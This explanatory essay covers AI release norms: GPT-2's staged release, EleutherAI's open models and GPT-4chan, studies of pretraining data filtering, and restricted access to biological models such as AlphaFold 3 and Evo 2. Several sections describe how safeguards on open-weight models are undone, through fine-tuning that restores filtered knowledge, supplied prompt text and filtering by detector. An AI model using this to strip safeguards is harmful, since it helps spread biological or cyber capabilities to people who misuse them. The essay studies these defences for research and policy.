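| February 14 | The 124-million model, a paper and code for generating text | The three larger models, the training code and the dataset |
| May | The 355-million model, sample outputs from all four models and part of the training data | The two largest models |
| August | The 774-million model, a technical report and a legal agreement that others could use to share models | The 1.5-billion model |
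| November 5 | The 1.5-billion model, with code and a program for detecting its output | Most of the training data |

In May, OpenAI argued that the 355-million-parameter model carried a much lower risk of misuse than the full one and that many groups could already train something similar. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. OpenAI also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model, the demand for good uses, and whether anyone was already misusing the smallest version. It began sharing the two largest models privately with partners in AI and security. To help researchers detect machine-written text, it published about 250,000 samples from each model at each setting.

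By August, OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was testing the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was examining whether detectors still work after someone has fine-tuned the model. In an early Cornell result, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would, so the result reflects what people can do with the model more than the quality of its unassisted writing. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

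OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had published a model as large as the full GPT-2. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. OpenAI took this as evidence that laboratories could coordinate, though with difficulty, because coordinating required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems.

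The coordination didn't last, and other groups had published larger language models by the time of the final release, which Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported the same day. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Cornell's readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. The small increase at the last step made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers had shown that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists. OpenAI had seen discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

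Comparing each model with the previous one is a sensible test of marginal risk at any one stage, but it can mislead over a long series, because a developer could reach a dangerous model through many steps that each seemed too small to justify stopping.

### Exaggeration and broken promises

Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised the delay because he did not consider such models dangerous. When his own team published a similar model that September, he now accepted that the models carried dangers but argued that researchers needed open access to them to prepare defences. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Gokaslan also objected to the length of OpenAI's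 delay, since researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software fault they have found.

Others complained that OpenAI had betrayed open science. It had announced record results on several tests while withholding the model, training code and data that other scientists needed to check them. For a laboratory that had promised in 2015 to encourage publication, this looked like a reversal, although OpenAI had given notice of it in its Charter. OpenAI also chose which partners got access during the nine months. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long 2021 report on large general-purpose models, noted that outside auditors in such arrangements may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, help decide who gets access.

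OpenAI gave the same reply to both complaints. It was not sure that withholding GPT-2 was the right decision, but it believed that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing stronger models, and it wanted to try one out. This answers the charge of exaggeration fairly well, because a laboratory can practise a procedure on a model that turns out to be harmless. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about open science. Some scientists couldn't check the results in 2019, and OpenAI alone had decided that they should accept this for the sake of models that did not yet exist.

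The replications show how long the decision delayed public access to a model like GPT-2. Several groups could build an equivalent within six months, and the two students released theirs publicly before OpenAI finished its staged release. But most of those who could have published early chose not to, so OpenAI's restraint had some influence on other groups for about half a year.

### What a developer buys by waiting

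Staged release makes sense if a developer can learn something during the wait that would change its decision. Suppose, for example, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of a loss of 60. Releasing it now is worth 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −2 on average, and never releasing it is worth zero. Waiting lowers the benefit to 8 but reveals whether the model is harmful. The developer then releases the model if it is harmless, which has an 80% chance, and otherwise withholds it and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 on average.

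The example assumes that waiting shows for certain whether the model is harmful. If the developer's tests instead catch a harmful model only half the time, and the developer releases anything that passes, the value of waiting falls to 1.2. If the tests catch harm less than about 38% of the time, the developer would do better never to release the model. If they catch nothing, the value of waiting is −4, which is worse than releasing at once. The example also assumes that nobody else releases an equivalent model, since the loss could then occur whatever the developer did.

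Neither assumption held fully for GPT-2. The second failed before November. On the first, OpenAI learned useful things about persuasion and detection, but seeing no misuse for a few months is weak evidence that none occurred, because a careful propagandist would try not to be noticed. Releasing models in order of size also assumes that a small model's abilities indicate what a larger one will do. The early stages would not have revealed an ability like GPT-3's three-digit addition, which the smaller versions almost entirely lacked. OpenAI reduced this problem by letting its partners study the full model before it went public.

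A developer that delays releasing a model's weights must also keep them secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper says that substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes several weeks and sometimes years, so 12 days would seldom be enough.

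In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, judged that the worries about GPT-2 had been overblown, according to The Decoder. He added that the episode had led to OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment, in which it releases successive systems and learns from each. Such hindsight doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to wait. In the example above, waiting is clearly the best choice, even though the model turns out to be harmless four times out of five. To show that OpenAI was wrong, a critic would have to argue that the danger looked negligible in February 2019, or that the delay yielded too little information to justify its drawbacks.

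### Attackers, defenders and the comparison with software

Both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before making it public. Critics used the field's arguments for prompt openness, especially that attackers will find a weakness anyway and that defenders need to know about it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments apply to AI. They asked whether a publication helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people who want to prevent it.

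How much a publication helps attackers depends first on what they would know without it. Some could make the discovery themselves or hear of it from other attackers, so they gain little from publication. Others could read the paper but lack the skill or money to use it. The attackers who gain most are those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone".

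A published scientific insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while code helps less skilled people and weights help anyone who cannot afford to train a model. By this reasoning, when OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper without the weights in February 2019, it mainly kept the model from people who lacked the money or expertise to rebuild it. A well-funded state propaganda agency might have managed without the weights, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its most capable potential abusers, since many others are less capable.

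Defenders may also already know about a danger, in which case a warning is redundant. If they don't, the warning's value depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software faults do well on these points. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the fault completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same fault unaided. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to work out the master key for a building from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't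 help its neighbour build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. They cite a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and cannot be fixed with a software update. Telling the public to distrust what it reads or hears may lead people to distrust true information as well.

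Many researchers hoped to solve this problem by detecting AI output automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that detection would be enough, partly because attackers can use a published detector to discard the text it would catch. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for study, found that text filtered this way was harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2's output, but OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. For example, if 1% of a million posts were machine-written and a detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

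Large companies are often the main defenders in AI, and they employ many researchers who could make the same discoveries, so they may learn little from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that carries a risk of misuse will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not claim that researchers should stop publishing. Their framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse, and it leaves out the other benefits of open research, which may be large enough to outweigh the harm.

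They also rejected the common defence that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish, so researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That question is useful for people designing a norm, and OpenAI's reply to its critics depends on something like it. But it is less useful to a laboratory whose competitors have not accepted the norm, and some groups have since made it their purpose to replicate withheld models.

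### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

OpenAI sought a shared publication norm through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. The two organisations hosted a dinner on the subject soon after the February announcement. Later in 2019 they began working with other research groups on a set of questions that scientists could ask before publishing. This work became a project on responsible publication norms for machine learning.

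The Partnership published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to say more in their papers about possible harms and to make such discussion a normal part of their work. It asked research leaders to review the likely consequences early in a project and to commend staff who identified bad ones. It recommended that conferences and journals have reviewers consider how well a paper deals with its consequences, and that they use a separate process for the riskiest papers. The recommendations did not specify when a laboratory should withhold a model or how long it should wait before releasing one.

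Conferences had already begun to move in this direction. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, and the next year it replaced the requirement with a checklist that covered possible harms. The Partnership's recommendations were voluntary and relied heavily on peer review, which a company can avoid by releasing a model as a product instead of submitting a paper. By then OpenAI had also moved away from the procedure it had tested with GPT-2. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through a service it controlled, and it did not later release the full weights.

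## EleutherAI's open models for safety research

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own service, so a group of volunteers set out to build a similar model that anyone could download. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, which began as a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to help. The volunteers worried about dangerous AI and thought openness would make it safer. EleutherAI is now a non-profit research institute with 15 staff, and it still describes large language models on its website as "both highly promising and potentially dangerous".

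EleutherAI recalled after its first year that its volunteers had to collect their own training data because OpenAI had given few details of GPT-3's. They assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. They then used donated computing power to train GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion) in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model, though it was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

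### The 2021 argument for release

EleutherAI explained its reasons for release in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The group acknowledged a trade-off but was "quite certain" that the benefits were greater, mainly because release would make more safety research possible. Nobody understood well how larger language models might become dangerous, and the group wanted researchers to find out while the models were still fairly harmless. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, requires access to the model's weights. Some abilities also appeared only in large models, which researchers without much money could not train themselves.

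EleutherAI also argued that withholding such models would not keep them from the most dangerous 1% of actors, who it expected to cause more than 99% of the harm. It claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple the model was to build. Several well-funded groups were already building their own. EleutherAI suspected companies of using safety as a pretext, since selling access through a service costs them little and lets them claim to be protecting the public. Cheap human "troll farms" could also spread disinformation without any language model.

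Finally, the group considered its planned model a small step. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so another model of that size was unlikely to cause one. But EleutherAI would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". Uncertainty about large models was therefore a reason both to release this model and to withhold a much larger one. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and the group did not say at what size it would stop releasing models. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition had risen from 8% to 80% with only a 13-fold increase in parameters.

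### Could others build the models anyway?

*Publication decisions for large language models* gives one analyst's estimates of how much OpenAI's secrecy slowed other developers. It estimates that EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, with a 90% range of one to six months. A lack of large enough datasets, and of code to prepare them, delayed EleutherAI by an estimated four more weeks. Meta, which had more staff and experience, would have finished OPT-175B, a model as large as GPT-3, only about two weeks sooner.

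These estimates support EleutherAI's claim about well-funded developers. They give less support to its remark that if volunteers could build such a model, "then just about anyone can". Its volunteers were unusually skilled, and they never trained a model as large as GPT-3. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a release most helps people who can use a model but could not have built it. EleutherAI could disregard these people only by assuming that a few highly capable actors would do nearly all the harm, and it offered no evidence for the 99% figure.

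### GPT-4chan

In May 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, began fine-tuning GPT-J on millions of posts from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for hateful and extremist content. Other researchers had already published the posts as a dataset. In June he let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, write on the board by itself, without telling the other users that they were talking to a program. He also put the model on Hugging Face and said he wanted to start a debate about the ethics of such systems. Hugging Face restricted access to the model, then disabled it. More than 300 technology experts signed a petition condemning what he had done.

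The bot probably did little harm beyond what the board's users were already doing, and researchers had shown in 2019 that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. To that extent, the episode fits EleutherAI's view of its models as a small step. But the person responsible lacked the funding to train a model from scratch. He combined a free model with a free dataset, and neither group of researchers could stop him.

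The comparison with GPT-3 also left out the value of supervision. GPT-J was smaller than GPT-3, but EleutherAI had no control over how Kilcher used it, whereas OpenAI could close the account of a customer who ran an undisclosed bot. Hugging Face could remove its copy of GPT-4chan, but anyone could still download GPT-J and repeat Kilcher's work. A release can therefore add risk even when the model has no new abilities. For the same reason, GPT-3's safe record as a supervised service was only weak evidence about how people would use an open model.

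### Leahy and Biderman

Leahy initially defended open release. In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, he described cheap, convincing digital content as part of an inevitable trend that "will not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". But he thought the group could let academics study the technology. In March 2022, a month after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, he co-founded Conjecture, a company for AI safety research. A year later he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, he warned that if people build systems more capable than humans and fail to control them, "the future belongs to them, not us". In 2026 he became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction.

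Stella Biderman and others at EleutherAI kept releasing models. In a written statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Biderman wrote that the founders believed "the non-release of the technology stifled innovation", especially research on what the models could do and how they were biased. EleutherAI still objects to leaving decisions about AI to the employees of a few companies.

These positions do not conflict directly. Leahy wants to stop companies from building systems far more powerful than anything EleutherAI has released, and in 2021 the group itself described a model it would withhold. But he has become less fatalistic about the trend. He used to argue that one group's restraint would change nothing, while his campaign assumes that governments could restrain everyone. If governments did stop well-funded developers from building more powerful models, EleutherAI could no longer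 justify releasing one by saying that others would build it anyway.

### Pythia and the record of training

As other organisations released more large models, EleutherAI turned to studying how models learn. In 2023 it published Pythia, a suite of models in different sizes, along with their checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved partway through training) and data order (the sequence of the training text). Researchers can use these to work out which text a model was trained on before any checkpoint and which text came next. With only the final weights, they can test what a model learned but cannot easily tell when it learned it or from which text.

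The experiment with ten copies of Pythia at each size depended on this record, because the final versions alone would not have shown that copies learned the same skill at different times. The neural network that predicts task scores also learned from intermediate versions of open models. Both studies address how predictable new abilities are, a question EleutherAI had given as a reason for openness.

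EleutherAI reports that its research has produced more than 200 papers and that people have downloaded its models over 100 million times. Download counts are a poor measure of safety, but these experiments confirm that some research needs much more than access through a service. They are weaker evidence that such research needs very large models. Small models with a complete training record were more useful in these experiments than a large model without one would have been, and they are less risky to publish. However, researchers cannot use them to study an ability that appears only in larger models.

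### How *Deep Ignorance* removed hazardous text

Pythia made research easier but did nothing to prevent misuse of more capable open models. Safety training offers such models little protection, since anyone with the weights can undo it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing text about it from the training data. The original idea was Biderman's, and the researchers worked at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

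As a proxy for knowledge related to biological threats, the researchers studied scientific facts that someone might need first but that are not unsafe in themselves. They searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms common in texts on the subject and rare elsewhere. About 90% of the documents passed. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms. The milder version did the same for most of the training data, but for the final stage a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

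The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and others on filtered versions. The settings were otherwise identical, so the researchers could attribute any difference in knowledge to the filtering.

They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with about 1,200 questions. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

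When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with "circuit breaking", which developers apply after training to disrupt a model's processing of forbidden subjects. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The stricter filter removed slightly more of the unwanted knowledge but slightly lowered the general-knowledge score.

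### How well the effect lasted

The researchers then trained the models further on biological papers, as someone trying to restore the missing knowledge might do. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. By this measure, filtering was more than ten times as resistant to further training as the best methods applied after the original training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text also weakened the effect of circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

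O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many and that anyone able to fine-tune a model could probably run more. They expected good training text to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP tests and accompanying documents had cost more than $200,000, even though the material was fairly harmless. In *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, EleutherAI called the effect "resistance" and avoided the stronger word "robustness". It did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data. In a less careful statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said that even after further training the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", although its score had risen.

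Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt or found by searching. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the researchers included the relevant passage in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied text. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, handled only text and were not trained to follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions about background facts are a limited guide to whether a model could help someone cause harm.

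Filtering also does not seem to work against harmful tendencies. Studies of models trained without toxic text have found that they are not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on any particular fact. Filtering would therefore have been little use against GPT-4chan, because Kilcher already had millions of hateful posts that he could use to train a filtered model to be hateful.

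EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* describes a release of 18 models, with 101 checkpoints from the main stage of training and 11 from the final one, so that others can attack and study the data-filtering safeguard. The researchers withheld their dataset of filtered training text as a precaution. Several companies had said that they filtered their data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or measured how much difference it made. EleutherAI had no trade secrets to protect, so it could publish such a comparison.

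### Work on filtering in 2026

Removing whole documents discards much harmless text and can miss a few revealing sentences on an otherwise unrelated page. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a thirtieth for whole-document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because developers would want to use them on much larger models.

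In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents from the training data, but added a second defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Text needed after filtering alone | Text needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
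|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | about 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | about 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | about 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | about 20 |

The advantage grew with model size, and general ability fell little, though the models also became somewhat worse at biology. The protection was still small in absolute terms, because 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of what the largest model was originally trained on. When the further training lasted longer, the suppressed models also lost their advantage over token-filtered ones on medical questions. The figures for filtering alone look much worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but they are hard to compare because this experiment measured how well models predicted medical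 text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well they answered biology questions.

Nobody yet knows how far these results extend to other kinds of knowledge. One open question in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is whether filtering can remove a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one, such as attacking computer systems and defending them. Another is whether a model could work out missing knowledge from harmless text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines how durable filtering is in biological models. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines invites work on classifiers that can find hazardous text without discarding large amounts of ordinary science.

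In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed data about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. No outsider had verified the result. The filtered model still did better than its unfiltered predecessor, so general progress had a larger effect than the filter in this case.

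*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable safeguards available for open weights but recommends combining it with others. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, has become more critical of filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he worried that companies were treating it as a complete solution and that his own paper had "painted a too rosy picture" of it. In 2025 he had argued that a model with a search tool would add little to what a person could do with the same tool. By autumn 2026 AI agents were running his experiments around the clock, and he found them a tremendous help even though he could write the code himself. He called it a failure of foresight to have judged filtering by what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025.

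O'Brien now thinks that a lasting solution must also stop a model from reasoning about hazardous information when someone supplies it, and that nobody yet knows how to do this. He still hopes open-weight models will survive, partly because independent safety researchers need models to study.

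## AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and restricted access in biology

Biologists also use open models, most of which learn from proteins or DNA instead of text. These models are smaller than the leading language models, so more laboratories can train and modify them, and developers usually publish the weights. But a model that helps design a medicine might also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Since 2024, developers and journals have restricted this work in several ways. Google DeepMind withheld the code of AlphaFold 3 for six months, Evo 2's developers left many viruses out of its training data, and the journal *Science* published a paper whose most sensitive material is available only to approved researchers.

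### AlphaFold 3 without its code

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. When *Nature* published the paper describing AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, DeepMind did not release the model's code or weights. Scientists could use it only through a web server, which limited the number of predictions per day and the small molecules they could choose.

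Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that within an hour scientists were emailing each other to complain that they could neither test nor reproduce DeepMind's claims. She and several colleagues wrote a protest letter to *Nature*, which more than 1,000 scientists signed. The signatories were "disappointed with the lack of code, or even executables", which are programs people can run without seeing the source code, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Under the journal's own policy, authors were to make their code promptly available to readers.

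This protest was about readers being unable to check the AlphaFold 3 paper's results on their own computers. The paper was free to read, whereas the 2018 boycott was over a paywall. Even the journal's reviewers may have been unable to check the results. According to the GGR Newsletter, a reviewer for *Nature* who co-wrote the letter had allegedly asked for the code several times without getting it.

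The newsletter also describes *Nature*'s editorial defending its decision. The journal pointed out that private money pays for most research, and argued that journals should engage with such work while ensuring that it is valid and reproducible. This is a reasonable concern, because a company that can't publish in a journal on its own terms may publish less. But that doesn't explain how the journal could ensure reproducibility without the code. An opinion piece in Undark argued that DeepMind should have posted the work as a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, and waited to publish in a journal until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the results. Scientists would have learned just as much about the model, and the company would have had to wait for the journal's endorsement.

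DeepMind explained the restriction by saying that the server balanced researchers' access against its own commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*, which quotes *Nature*. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spinoff, was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity and ethical concerns also played a part, but Undark notes that DeepMind never explicitly said so.

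DeepMind soon gave way and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on November 11, 2024, for non-commercial use only. Scientists had to request the weights separately and needed an academic affiliation. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that approval took two to three days. These terms fit the commercial reason much better than the biosecurity one, because they exclude even a drug company with excellent security, and an academic affiliation reveals little about what a person intends to do with the weights.

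The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and the American start-up Chai Discovery had already built similar models from the published description. Later in November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, whose code and weights companies may also use. These models showed that the method worked for other groups, although they could not confirm the scores DeepMind had reported for its own weights. They also show that the restriction would have achieved little as a security measure, since the paper contained enough detail for well-equipped groups to build something similar within months.

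### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter in a sequence. According to Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* (2026), it wasn't obvious beforehand what a model trained on DNA could do. It turned out that Evo 2 could predict which changes in human genes are likely to cause disease, without being trained specifically for that task. It could also write new DNA sequences that resembled the genomes of simple organisms.

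The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities and released it in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes the model as the largest fully open biological AI model at the time of its release. The developers published the weights, the training data and the code for training and running the model, so a laboratory with enough computing power could repeat the training from the beginning. Nobody outside DeepMind could do this with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024.

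The developers made one large exception to this openness by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. After the release of an earlier version, Evo 1, experts had warned that people might misuse an open model in unanticipated ways, and the developers worked with some of these experts on Evo 2. They kept bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, in the data. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that researchers have since used genome models to design bacteriophages,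 which may help fight antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

Brixi and colleagues used three tests to check whether the exclusion had worked. They first measured the model's perplexity, a version of the loss that shows how uncertain the model is about the next letter. DNA has four letters, so a model that gave each an equal chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded kinds of virus. They then compared its predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The predictions matched the measurements fairly well for bacterial and human proteins but did not correlate with them for proteins from viruses that infect humans. Finally, they tried to get the model to produce proteins from human viruses, and the results were effectively random.

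The exclusion also makes the model nearly useless to scientists who study human viruses to make vaccines, and to those who study viruses of crops and livestock. The developers accepted this loss so they could publish everything else. They also warned that further training on a specific task might get around the exclusion.

### How durable the exclusion is

Black and colleagues tested that possibility in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) by fine-tuning Evo 2 on some of the missing kinds of genome. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also did better than a copy fine-tuned on bacteriophages, so the improvement came from the kind of data and not just from more training. But the recovery was limited. On a harder prediction task, the fine-tuned model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

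Nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 on all the viruses, so Black and colleagues could not tell how much of the lost ability had come back. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) solves this problem with smaller models trained on proteins. The researchers, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data included viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on everything else. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but almost exactly as much for other proteins. Most of the loss on this task came from a single family of viruses.

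Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. Larger models needed more fine-tuning, but even the largest needed only modest computing resources. The researchers concluded that filtering is moderately effective but that someone with the relevant data can undo it. This result is more discouraging than the language-model result in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two experiments measured different abilities.

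The exclusion therefore protects mainly against people who use the model as released, and much less against someone who knows how to fine-tune it and can download the missing genomes. None of these tests involved making anything in a laboratory, so they show how well models predict, which is only one part of what an attacker would need.

### Grading biological data by risk

If fine-tuning on public data can undo the exclusion, access to the data matters as much as access to the model. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, made this point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She thought legitimate researchers should have the data, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". Developers also have no expert guidance on which data is dangerous, so some guess. EBRC (2026), an engineering biology consortium, notes in a memo that US federal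 rules on the most dangerous pathogens cover physical possession of them but not access to their genetic sequences.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke, Pannu and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
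| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Certain properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | How dangerous and how treatable viruses that infect humans are |
| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form |

Data at level 0 would stay completely open. Higher levels would have increasingly strict controls, a form of tiered access in which applicants must pass stricter checks to get riskier material. Some controls would record who downloads what, limit how much a person can download, or flag unusual behaviour. For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, in which scientists send programs to run on the data instead of receiving a copy, and staff check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already study health records this way through a system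 called OpenSAFELY.

These controls would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can recall genomes that are already on thousands of computers. Bloomfield and colleagues expect functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a genetic change does, to be the most useful for an attacker's model, because these effects are hard to work out from a sequence alone. If so, controlling future measurements could achieve a lot. But the researchers acknowledge that several models already predict some properties of viruses from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the system if such models became good enough.

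They also argue that controlling data would make it safer to publish models, because people would find it harder to get the data for harmful fine-tuning. More biological models could then have open weights, except those trained on the most hazardous data inside a trusted research environment, since the proposal would forbid taking their weights out of that environment.

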